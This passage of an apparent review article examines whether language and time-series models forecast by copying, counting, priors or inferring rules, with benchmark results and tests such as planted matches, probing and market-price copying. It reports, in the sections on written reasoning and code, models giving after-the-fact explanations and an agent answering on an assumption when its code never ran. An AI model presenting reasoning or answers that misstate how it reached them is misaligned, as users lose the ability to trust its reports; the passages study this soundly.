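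The table gives average errors on solar power, electricity load, traffic, finance and climate data. Errors are measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, writing the numbers | 0.726 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the task | 0.308 |
| Repeat the last stretch of the history | 0.267 |
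| Chronos-2 | 0.172 |
| Chronos-2, trained on the task | 0.129 |
| TimeOmni-o1 | 0.116 |

Plain copying beat the language model even after the model was trained. Output format was part of the problem, since fewer than half of the model's forecasts were readable before training. Most of TimeOmni-o1's accuracy comes from Chronos-2, and access to the text lowers the error by another 10%. An otherwise identical system trained without written reasoning had an error about 6% higher.

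Nguyen and colleagues gave the language model even less control. Their time-series model proposes continuations, and the language model ranks them by how well they fit the text but cannot change a number. On Context-is-Key, this lowered the error from 0.274 to between 0.258 and 0.264 with Chronos, and from 0.254 to between 0.245 and 0.251 with TimesFM. Adding irrelevant sentences to the text raised this method's error by about 2%, compared with 29% for a language model that reasoned and wrote the forecast itself.

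They also report a reduction of up to 60% on the second benchmark, but that figure overstates the language model's contribution. They scored Chronos on one random sample per forecast, while the combined system chose from 64 samples and favoured those near the middle. Picking a central sample would have improved Chronos's score without any language model.

### Running code on the data

Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, tested two open models on multiple-choice questions about time series, such as whether a trend is present. The models could reason in writing in all three setups. In the first, they saw the numbers but couldn't run code. In the second, they could access the numbers only through Python. In the third, they saw the numbers and could also use Python.

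| Benchmark and model | Numbers only | Code only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

The models did best every time with both the numbers and code, but code alone made Qwen worse. The comparison is somewhat biased toward code, because gpt-oss-120b hit its limit on written reasoning in 26.8% of its numbers-only answers on TimeSeriesExam, compared with 4.2% of its code-only answers.

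When models used code, their typical mistake was trusting a result too much. A language model reviewed the answers and found that about a quarter of the code-only cases used an unsuitable method within a sensible overall strategy. One agent measured the period of a square wave by counting changes of sign. The sign stopped changing halfway through, so the agent treated the rest of the series as constant and missed a change in the pattern that it might have noticed by looking at the numbers.

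Tools can also give the model other people's forecasts to copy. For example, the agent in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, receives market prices for some questions.

### Recovering equations from data

A language model may remember an equation instead of inferring it from the data, so finding the correct equation doesn't prove that the model has gone beyond copying, even though the equation applies to values that the data do not contain. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B data from 63 known dynamical systems and let it revise its equations over 100 rounds. It recovered 17 exactly, but only 2 when the researchers replaced the names of the systems and variables with neutral labels.

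An equation can also fit the training run closely and still be wrong. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini proposed equations for the systems with neutral labels, and none had the right form. Their median squared error was about 0.00000002 times the variance on the training run but 3.45 times the variance from a new starting point, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

Abhyankar and colleagues' own system uses the language model only to suggest which mathematical operations to try. A conventional program called PySR then searches for formulas and fits them, and the system collects new data from starting points where the candidate formulas' predictions differ most. The system recovered the correct form of 70.8% of the equations. Without a language model, PySR recovered 18.7% on a fixed dataset and 62.3% when another method chose extra data for it, so most of the improvement came from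 more informative data.

Earlier tests tried to prevent recall by altering the equations. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 textbook equations into 111 rearranged ones by solving for a different variable, and added 128 others with invented terms. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. GPT-4o-mini found 7.2% without seeing any data, but this figure is low partly because the researchers had removed problems that a language model could solve without data. *A-SR* (2026) adds that a rearranged equation can still contain recognisable pieces.

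Newer systems do much better on the rearranged equations. *InsightSR* (2026) raised the best score for numerical accuracy from 50.45% to 80.18%, although an equation can predict accurately without having the right form.

The most informative test of current models is in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026). They gave 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, Python and up to 30 turns on each of 118 scientific problems. For one part, they added new terms to a published law and built a simulator of the altered law. The models chose which experiments to run and then submitted a formula.

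Huang and colleagues first checked which published laws the models could write down from the variable names alone. Every model could do this for 11 laws, and none could for 46. Across all the models, recovery of the published part fell from 92% on the 11 familiar laws to 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones, so memory helped with that part. Recovery of the complete altered law was 12% to 13% whether or not the original was familiar. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the altered laws overall and 39% of those based on unfamiliar ones. Memory of the published law can't supply the new terms, so GPT-6's results are good evidence that a current model with tools can sometimes infer a law's structure from data.

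The other part used real data. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

Models also don't always submit their best formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher on average than the one it submitted. The gap was 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some gap is unavoidable because the researchers identified the best candidate using data the models had not seen. *NewtonBench* (2025) found that access to code made some stronger models settle too early on a poor law.

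### Does the written reasoning explain the number?

Written reasoning might fail to explain an answer because the answer doesn't depend on the text, or because the answer does depend on it but the text misdescribes how the model found the pattern. In the sales example, we could test the first possibility by changing 1.5 to 1.4 in the reasoning, deleting the result and letting the model continue. If the model uses the written reasoning, its answer should change from 27 to 25.2.

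Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on TimeOmni-o1. They replaced the instruction's statement about the size of an event's effect with five others, from lowest to highest, and made a new forecast from each. The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the edits and moved in the right direction 97.0% of the time. So the forecast depends on the instruction, but the test doesn't show that the reasoning before the instruction determined the instruction's content. Training also rewarded Chronos-2 for using the instruction, so this is weak evidence about ordinary language models.

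For questions answered in text, Zhang and colleagues had another language model rate how well the reasoning supported each answer. The average rating was 4.90 out of 5 for correct answers and 4.43 for wrong ones. They argue that reasoning invented to justify an answer would support right and wrong answers equally. But a hard question could lead to both muddled reasoning and a wrong answer without either causing the other.

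The way models learn to write such reasoning is another reason to doubt it. Developers often train them on reasoning that another model wrote after being given the correct answer, which *BrainCoT* (2026) describes as closer to after-the-fact explanation. The forecasting explanations used to train TimeOmni-o1 were written this way, with the future values visible. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained on examples of reasoning often imitated them superficially, with flawed logic. A model trained only by rewarding good forecasts was reasonably accurate, but its reasoning was hard to read. *TFRBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models invent events or causes to justify a prediction.

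Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning leaves out much of how the model reached it. The line "18 × 1.5 = 27" does not describe how the network multiplied, and Nikankin and colleagues' work suggests that it may combine many partial heuristics. The line also does not explain how the model found the 1.5, which it may have done by copying a ratio.

### What code makes it possible to check

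When a program produces the forecast, anyone with the program and the data can rerun it. They can see which values it used, read the fitted growth factor and check what it predicts for sales of 500, far outside the list. They can also add a candidate that the model left out. If the model answers immediately, researchers have to look for the rule in the network's activations. They can read a rule stated in written reasoning, but can't be sure that the model applied it.

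The program does not record why the model tried those candidates, or whether the formula it chose came from its training data. A log of every run would at least show the rejected candidates, which matters because a good fit is weaker evidence after 50 attempts than after one.

Users also need to check that the answer came from the program. In Rechtorík and colleagues' code-only setup, about 6% of answers were not based mainly on code results, and only 42.0% of those were correct, compared with 63.7% overall. One agent never got its code to run, so it answered by assuming that two series were positively correlated. The researchers could see this because they used open models. Developers of commercial models often withhold or restrict access to the reasoning, so a user may see only the answer.

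## Tests that tell the mechanisms apart

A user who sees only a model's answers can learn a good deal about how it forecasts by comparing them with the answers of simple methods and by changing the list. Researchers who have the model's weights can also change its internal computations. The tests that use only answers make sense to run first, because they take less work and may rule out a mechanism before anyone needs to change the model's internals.

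### Comparing mistakes with simple methods

The test needs a series on which the mechanisms would give different forecasts. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026), which tests whether forecasts respond correctly to a machine's control inputs, left out one dataset because a copying method could predict it with zero error. The machine's output in that dataset repeated every 624 values.

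On a suitable series, the tester should run at least five baselines on the same context the model receives:

1. the last-value forecast
2. a seasonal repeat
3. context parroting, with several match lengths
4. transition counts, with the values sorted into bins
5. an autoregression, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of the last few, with weights fitted to the context.

An ordinary autoregression is linear, so it can't fit the parabola of the logistic map. The control-input study also fitted autoregressions with squared and cubed terms, which can fit that curve. It used the last quarter of the context to decide how many past values each autoregression should include, then refitted it on the whole context.

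If a model is about as accurate as copying, that is weak evidence that it copies, because two methods can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. In the six-step logistic forecast from the first section, the true sixth value was 0.412 and copying predicted 0.142. A forecast of 0.682 would be off by the same amount in the other direction, but only a forecast near 0.142 would match copying's mistake. If a model keeps making the same mistakes as copying on lists where copying fails, it is probably copying.

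The model's errors and the parrot's can also agree simply because both are measured from the same true value. Once a copied forecast no longer follows the series, even the mean forecast's errors have a correlation of about 0.71 with the parrot's. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison with a parrot that copies a stretch from a random place in the context. A model that copies the best match should agree much more with the original parrot than with the random one.

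In a related test of Chronos, Zhang and Gilpin measured how closely the last 30 values of each context matched the most similar earlier stretch. Chronos's forecasts depended more on the closeness of this match than did those of NBEATS, a network they trained separately on each system. The comparison with NBEATS matters because a series with close matches may be easier for any method to forecast.

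A similar comparison can test for counting. Bao, Lai and Gilpin built a transition table from a transformer's predictions by pooling all contexts that end in the same few values. This hides any influence of earlier values, so a good match with the system's own table does not prove that the model only counts.

### Removing a match or planting a false one

Changing the list can show whether a particular part of it affects the forecast. Here are the ten logistic values again, though a real test would use many lists of several hundred values:

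0.500, 0.975, 0.095, 0.335, 0.869, 0.443, 0.962, 0.142, 0.475, 0.973

The best match for 0.973 is 0.975, which was followed by 0.095. If the tester drops the first three values, the best remaining match is 0.962, and a copied forecast moves from 0.095 to 0.142, while the rule still gives 0.102. Cutting a match out of the middle would create a false transition where the two ends meet. In a long list, the tester may have to do this anyway, and should then also cut random stretches of the same length and compare the effects.

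Planting a false match usually has a larger effect. Suppose the tester puts 0.973, 0.600 at the start of the list. Copying then predicts 0.600, while the rule still predicts 0.102. A model that pools over similar values would split its probability between 0.6 and about 0.1. Planting more copies helps separate these cases. If one in ten good matches is false, pooling should give the false continuation about 10% of the probability, while copying the closest match could give it nearly all. Even a forecaster that uses the rule might give the false continuation some probability, because the planted pair is evidence that the rule has exceptions.

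The tester can also plant 0.972 instead of 0.973. An ordinary induction head should respond much less to the near match. This test would address the main uncertainty about whether induction heads in language models can do context parroting.

### Shifting, shuffling and renaming

Adding 33 to every number should add 33 to the forecast, whether the model copies, counts or fits a rule. If the forecast moves by some other amount, it depends on the particular numbers and not only on their pattern, perhaps because the model has a prior about round numbers or because the tokenizer splits the new numbers differently. Multiplying every number by a constant tests the same thing. Either change has to be made after any rescaling, which would otherwise undo it.

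Another test shifts only the latest part of the list. A forecaster that copies values returns to the old level, while one that copies steps continues from the new level, as Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did in the first-difference study. A forecaster that uses a rule should continue from the new level only if the rule is the same at every level.

Shuffling the early part of the context shows how much its order matters. Zhang and Gilpin cut Chronos's context into blocks of k values and shuffled all but the last block. With sufficiently long contexts, Chronos forecast better from the shuffled context than from the last k values alone. They conclude that Chronos uses the earlier values to estimate how often single values and short sequences occur. But shuffling kept the order within each block, so Chronos could also have copied from within one. Longer forecasts would help settle this, because a copied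 forecast should reproduce the jump at the end of a block, while a forecast based on the rule should not.

Renaming the quantity should change the forecast only if the model uses a learned prior. A good test compares the real name, a neutral label and a plausible wrong name. Nafar and colleagues used wrong names in their insurance data, for example replacing "smoker" with "married". The results were the same as with neutral labels, so the real names did more than make the prompt look natural.

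### Changing the rule partway through

Copying and counting are slow to adapt when the process changes. Suppose the growth rate r drops from 3.9 to 3.5 just after the ninth value, 0.475. The tenth value is then 0.873 instead of 0.973. For the next value:

- copying from the closest match, 0.869, gives 0.443
- the old rule gives 0.432
- the rule with the new r gives 0.388.

Getting the new r from a single step requires the form of the equation, so a forecast near 0.388 would be evidence of dynamical inference. A forecast near 0.43 could come from copying or from a forecaster that treated the unusual step as noise. Adding more values after the change would show how quickly the forecast adapts. *Context parroting* recommends this kind of test, in which a model has to infer a hidden parameter or predict behaviour it has not seen, because copying can score well on ordinary accuracy measures.

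Gradual change is harder to interpret. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos's accuracy fell steadily as they made the series less stable over time. They attribute this to copying, but this instability would also make a rule harder to estimate.

If a system has a known input, such as the voltage to a motor, the tester can keep the past data fixed and change the future input. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* compares the difference between a model's forecasts for two future inputs with the difference the real system would show. A method that matches only past outputs would give the same forecast for both inputs.

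### Asking about a value outside the observed range

On its attractor at r = 3.9, the logistic map stays between about 0.095 and 0.975. A tester can replace the latest value with 0.01 or 0.99, both outside that range, and ask for the next one. A straight-line extrapolation extends the map's slope at the edge of the range, and a forecaster could estimate that slope from a long list of values.

| Method | Forecast after 0.01 | Forecast after 0.99 |
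|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Copy the nearest case | 0.335 | 0.095 |
| Copy the nearest step | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| Copy the nearest ratio | 0.035 | 0.097 |
| Extend a straight line | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| Use the rule | 0.039 | 0.039 |

After 0.01, a forecast near 0.335 suggests copying or narrow smoothing. It doesn't show that the model can't extend the rule, because the model might have treated 0.01 as a typing error. A forecast near 0.067 suggests that the model has picked up the local slope but not the curve. With only the ten values above, the line through the two nearest cases would give 0.082.

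A forecast near 0.039 rules out copying the nearest value or step, but not copying a ratio. In the list, 0.095 was followed by a number 3.53 times as large, and 3.53 × 0.01 is 0.035, which is too close to 0.039 to tell the two methods apart reliably. Adding a constant to every number helps, because it changes the ratios. If the tester writes 0 as 100 and 1 as 900, then 0.095 and 0.335 become 176 and 368, a ratio of about 2.09. Copying that ratio turns the inserted 108 into about 226, while the rule gives 131. The second question also clearly separates ratio copying from the rule, although it barely separates the rule from the straight line. A model that answers about 0.039 both times has passed a much harder test than one that does so once.

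Even then, the model may have recognised the logistic map, a standard textbook example, and recalled its equation. It would still be using a rule, but the rule would come partly from what it learned in training. Using an altered equation that is not in any textbook would make recall less likely.

Liu and colleagues objected to this kind of test because the inserted value breaks the list's own rule. A control can measure how much that matters. After an inserted 0.6, which is within the list's range, the rule gives 0.936, and copying from a long list gives nearly the same value. If the model gets this right but fails after 0.01, the broken rule is probably not the reason it fails.

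The tester should look at the whole distribution of answers, or at many samples, instead of an average. An average of 0.19 could come from a model that answers 0.335 half the time and 0.039 the other half.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports a simpler out-of-range test in which a language model received two points from a function, with inputs between −5 and 5, and had to predict the function's values at much larger inputs. Some functions were straight lines, which keep rising or falling, and others were bell curves, which fall towards zero. The study concludes that the model's predictions were not restricted to the familiar range. Two points are enough to determine a line, but extrapolating a bell curve correctly also requires an assumption about its shape.

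### Removing attention heads

If the model's weights are open, researchers can remove its induction heads and measure how much less probability it gives to the correct continuation. They should compare this drop across number lists with a useful earlier match, the same lists with the match removed, and ordinary text. If the heads help by copying, the drop should occur mainly on the lists with a match. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads shows how much of the drop could come from removing any heads.

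This test can miss copying. Backup heads may take over when researchers remove the main ones, so a small effect doesn't prove that the removed heads weren't copying. The copying circuit may also be spread through the network. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers reduced copying less than removing the same number from all layers.

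A standard induction score may also pick the wrong heads. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studied how small language models copy numbers from their written reasoning into an answer. It compared the 20 heads with the highest induction scores with the 20 that mattered most when patched. The two groups shared seven heads in Gemma, five in Llama and only two in Qwen, which is close to chance. The researchers calculated the scores on digits and mathematical symbols, so the mismatch in Qwen did not come from scoring the heads on words.

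Some effects are also very small. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested four models, removing four different numbers of heads from each. Removing induction heads reduced copying more than removing random heads in 13 of the 16 settings, but the median difference in probability was about 0.00004.

Even a clear effect would not separate copying from counting, because both can use the induction circuit.

### Probing and patching

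Probing can find a quantity that a model doesn't use. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried to address this by combining probes with interventions. They trained 25 small transformers on the positions and velocities of frictionless springs, with a different frequency and time step in each series. They considered three standard ways to calculate the next state. One combines several past states, another uses successive derivatives, and the third multiplies the current state by an exact matrix. Each method requires different intermediate quantities, so the researchers looked for all of them.

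| Test | Past states | Derivatives | Exact matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R-squared when probing for the quantities | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of activations' variance that the quantities explain | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing with activations rebuilt from the quantities | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Probes found signs of all three methods, but replacing the activations worked far better for the exact matrix than for the other two. The researchers also made artificial activations from the exact matrix alone. Probes for the other two methods scored almost as well on these as on the real activations, so the signs of those methods may be by-products of the matrix. This is good evidence that small transformers trained on springs can estimate a rule from context. The evidence is much weaker for springs with friction, where none of the three sets of quantities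 explained more than 16% of the variance.

Patching can also miss a quantity the model uses. In a simpler task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers to infer the slope w in y = wx from examples. Editing the stored w changed the answers as expected in only four transformers and partly worked in five more. The other 16 may store w in a form the intervention missed, or they may not need it. Given one example and a new x, a model can multiply the example's y by the ratio of the new x to the example's x to get the right answer without calculating w.

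Liao and Cao suggest two controls for swapping a quantity between runs: the same swap in a random direction, and a swap in a direction found by a probe trained on shuffled values. Neither should affect the output in the predicted way. A swap can miss extra copies of a quantity. It can also make a model appear to use a quantity that it doesn't, because swapping a simple weighted sum of the outputs may change them for purely algebraic reasons. When the controls work, the test can help show how a model will perform under new conditions. Among models from which a probe could read the right quantity perfectly, the degree to which they used it correlated at 0.97 with their accuracy outside the training range.

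### Internal tests on time-series models

Patching experiments on time-series models have mostly traced where information goes, which is easier than finding out what the model calculates with it. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) used pairs of histories, one with and one without an event in a series that should affect another. Blocking all direct attention between the two series completely removed the event's effect on the forecast in both Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. In TimesFM-3, much of the transfer happened in the twelfth of 20 blocks of layers. Chronos-2 relied on both early and late blocks, so cutting attention in only one could underestimate the connection. These results identify the route, but the model could have sent either a copied response or an estimated rule along it.

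*time2time* (2025) moved activations from data on the 2008 market crash into forecasts from calm 2017 data. The forecasts changed in similar ways in Chronos models of every size. The activations may have carried a general idea of a crash, as the study suggests, or something simpler, such as a steep downward slope.

*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) removed individual features from Chronos-T5-Large 392 times, and the forecast got worse every time. This suggests the features matter, but such a uniform result doesn't distinguish features that copy from features that do something else.

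*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the rule from the data. The researchers moved activations that a model had formed from one history into its forecasts for separate queries, and they report that information about the rule remained useful there. An estimated coefficient should help with a different query, but a copied continuation should not. The activations might also help by carrying the history's average level or amount of noise, so the best control is a history with the same level and noise but a different rule.

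### What each mechanism predicts

The table assumes a long list and a model that uses only one mechanism. "Copying" means copying values unless the table mentions steps.

| Test | Copying | In-context statistics | Learned prior | Dynamical inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors with parroting | Same mistakes | Some shared mistakes | Mostly different mistakes | Mostly different mistakes |
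| Delete the best match | Switches to the next match | Little change | No change | Little change |
| Plant false matches | Follows the closest | Shifts with their number | No change | Little change at first |
| Shift every number | Shifts equally | Shifts equally | May shift by another amount | Shifts equally |
| Shift only the latest part | Returns to the old level, or keeps the new one if copying steps | Returns to the old level | Depends on the prior | Depends on the rule |
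| Shuffle early blocks | Repeats the false jumps | Some wrong transitions | No change | Rule harder to estimate |
| Rename the quantity | No change | No change | Changes | No change |
| Change a parameter midway | Repeats old behaviour | Adapts slowly | Depends on the prior | Adapts after a few values |
| Ask about 0.01 | About 0.335, or 0.250 if copying steps | At least 0.335 | A familiar kind of value | About 0.039 |
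| Remove induction heads | Large loss | Large loss | Small loss | Depends on the circuit |

Real models may mix these mechanisms, so a partial response is often the most likely result. Planting different numbers of false matches, or moving the last value out of range in small steps, shows how the mixture changes, which a single test can't show.

Chronos's advantage over parroting on short contexts suggests that the mechanism may also depend on the list's length. The tester should therefore repeat each test at several lengths, and keep the length fixed when deleting or planting a match so that a change in length can't explain the result.

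A model that has memorized a series can forecast it correctly and give the same forecast however the list is changed, which looks like using a robust rule. Testing on newly simulated series, or on real series recorded after the model's training ended, avoids this problem.

### Testing through an interface that returns only text

The tester can run all the baselines and changes to the list through an ordinary text interface, but without access to probabilities, they have to sample many answers to each version. Suppose a planted match raises the share of answers near the planted value from 10% to 30%. With 100 independent samples of each version, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the effect would be clear. The tester would miss it with settings that make the model give the same answer every time.

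Removing heads, probing and patching all require access to the model's internals. A tester without that access can compare the model's outputs with those an induction circuit would produce, but can't establish that the model contains one.

A model behind a text interface may also reason or run code out of view, even when asked for only a number. An answer of 0.039, for example, could come from a program that fitted a parabola. The test would then describe the whole system, not what the network does when it continues a list directly. If the interface allows it, the tester should collect one set of samples with reasoning and tools off and another with them on. The tester should also use the same model version throughout, since an update between the original and changed lists could be mistaken for an effect of changing the list.

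## What this means for forecasting, planning and risk estimates

Testing whether a model is copying or modeling takes work, and some users can skip it. An electricity company forecasting tomorrow's hourly demand loses little if its model copies a similar day from last year.

Copying works well when a process is stationary (its behaviour doesn't change over time), keeps returning to similar states and has a long enough record to contain them. The more quantities matter, the longer the record must be. Suppose a past moment matches today if each relevant quantity differed from its current value by at most 10% of its range. If the quantities vary evenly and independently, about one moment in 5 matches on one quantity, one in 25 on two and one in 3,125 on five. With ten quantities it is about one in 9.8 million, so a company with hourly data would wait more than 1,100 years on average for a match.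 Electricity demand is easier to match because daily, weekly and yearly cycles drive much of it.

In-context statistics also works under these conditions and does better than copying when the data are noisy. A sensible check is to run both the model and context parroting on recent data. If the model isn't more accurate, the company can use context parroting, which costs less to run.

### Forecasts that repeat a market price

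If a prompt includes someone else's forecast, a language model can copy that forecast instead of anything in the record. The forecast usually comes from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from forecasting platforms, so a model may have seen the human forecasts in training or found them through search. A claim that the model matches human forecasters could then be circular. Paleka and colleagues don't prove that copying has inflated any published result. They recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, so that evaluators can safely show the system the market price.

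ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, half of them from markets and other forecasting platforms. On its tournament leaderboard, the prompt for these market questions includes the market price, usually from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A very good independent forecaster might also agree closely with the market, but that many exact matches are hard to explain without copying. GPT-4.5 led all the models on market questions, including several newer ones.

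Two calculations from 2026 show how much copying earns. Both use the Brier Index, which is

100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

Murphy found that submitting the market price on 200 questions from late 2025 scored 81.5, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Murphy's agent, which saw the price and could also search the web, scored 2.3 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about data series, which have no market price, the same agent beat historical base rates by a statistically significant 4.5 points. The agent therefore had some forecasting skill, but copying the market price would have earned nearly all of its score on market questions.

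The other calculation is from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post. It covers the whole benchmark as of August 2026 and uses the official adjustment for question difficulty, so its scores are not comparable with Murphy's.

| Forecaster, market questions | Adjusted Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
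| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models did little better than if they had answered 50% every time. When given the price, they did worse than if they had submitted it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have.

Dominus's more dramatic main claim is that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. However, that comparison uses the price on the day the forecast was due, about ten days newer than the one in the prompt. The newer price had a mean Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the older one. Someone who copied the price they saw would therefore also have done worse than the newer price, so the comparison with 70.9 is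 fairer.

### What a forecaster can add to the price

The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right", so their lead over a system that only copies it measures what they added. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi AI's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

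A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve on the market price when the two are combined. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system that searches the news. On questions from heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. This can happen when the system and the market make different mistakes. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that the sizes of models' errors correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41 with the sizes of the market's errors. The models did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. When the price is already 97%, disagreeing with it can improve a forecast only slightly but can make it much worse.

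A model that repeats a price the user can already see adds no information, even if it scores well. The user should ask how accurate the model is when the price is hidden, and how much it improves on the price when the price is included in its input.

### Different models, similar errors

People often ask several models and average the answers. This helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ. If k forecasts have the same error variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by

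(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For three forecasts, the factor is 0.33 if the errors are unrelated, 0.47 if ρ is 0.2 and 0.85 if ρ is 0.77.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. This is weaker evidence than it appears for Spiro's conclusion that the three act as a single noisy oracle, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If half of all events happen, two people who independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 1 have errors with a correlation of 0.75. A high correlation means that averaging the forecasts helps little, but the reason may be that the events are hard to predict.

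The same study contains better evidence of a shared mistake. Each of the three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts can't remove the bias.

Newer models also make similar errors, at least within one company's range. Li and colleagues compared the squared errors of four Claude and two Qwen models and found an average correlation of 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on questions resolved after June 2025. The rise came mostly from the Claude models, which gave similar cautious answers to the newer questions. One explanation is that models differ more in what they remember than in how they forecast. The Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 on the newer questions, only slightly better than the 0.216 from giving every question the same base rate. But they answered from the question alone, without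 search or market prices, so these scores underestimate what current systems can do.

Other studies found that models varied enough to make combining their forecasts useful. Douven learned weights for 15 models from older questions, and on newer questions the weighted forecasts beat each individual model and all the simple averages. Adding more models does not always help, though. In a Metaculus tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

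A user who wants independent opinions should compare how the models' past forecasts varied across questions with the same outcome, so that the shared outcome doesn't account for their agreement. The models should also work from different information, because if they all copy the same price, their agreement adds no information beyond that price.

### When a series breaks from its past

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. How much it worsens a copying model's forecasts depends on whether the new values look different from the old ones.

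Suppose a shop's weekly sales stay between 80 and 120 for 200 weeks. A competitor then closes, and sales settle between 180 and 220. In the first new week, the nearest match is a week with sales of about 120, which was probably followed by sales close to 100, so a copied forecast is far too low. Within a few weeks, the record contains enough of the new values that both copying and smoothing over similar values recover. Only a forecaster that averages the whole record stays wrong for long, and after ten weeks at about 200 it still forecasts only 105.

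A change that doesn't affect the range of values is harder to notice. Suppose the chance that one dry day follows another rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after 200 dry days. After 50 more dry days, typically 165 of the 250 will have been followed by another dry day, so a forecaster that counts transitions will estimate the chance at 0.66. Today's weather doesn't show that most of those transitions predate the change.

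Language models can in principle avoid both problems because they can read about the competitor closing. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts made by people, quotes Warren Hatch in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* as saying that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". That is too strong for a system that searches the news, but some evidence supports a weaker version. Li and colleagues found that Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on lightly traded ones before the models' training cutoffs, but did worse on the heavily traded ones after the cutoffs. The models may have remembered the earlier famous events, and they seem to find such events hard when they have to predict them.

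Results on number series are mixed. Written reasoning helped the model in *LLM Flow Processes* find a change of direction, but one of Rechtorík and colleagues' coding agents missed a change. Overall accuracy can hide such failures because few weeks come right after a change. A forecaster's record should include a separate score for the period just after a change, using changes that happened after the model's training ended. Another check is to tell the model about a change without giving it new data and see whether its forecast moves by a sensible amount.

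### Predicting the effect of an untried action

Planning requires forecasting what will happen if we do something we have not been doing, and the record may contain no example of it.

Suppose inflow raises a reservoir's level by 0.5 metres a day. The operators run a pump that lowers the level by 1.5 metres on any day that starts at 7 metres. The level goes 6, 6.5, 7, 6, 6.5, 7, and so on. The operators want to know what will happen if they leave the pump off at 7 metres.

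| Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last day that started at 7 | 7 led to 6 | 6.0 |
| Copy the closest day with the pump off | 6.5 led to 7 | 7.0 |
| Copy that day's step | 7 + 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Work out the inflow and the pumping rate | 7 + 0.5 − 0 | 7.5 |

A forecaster that copies the level predicts a fall of a whole metre, because the pump always ran at 7 metres in the record. One that only compared pump days with other days might make the worse mistake of concluding that pumping raises the level, because the pump runs when the water is high.

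Copying the step from a day with the same action gives the right answer here because the inflow doesn't depend on the level. If the reservoir widened towards the top, the same inflow would raise the level more slowly there, and a forecaster who copied steps from days at 6 and 6.5 metres would miss this. The forecaster would need to know the reservoir's shape.

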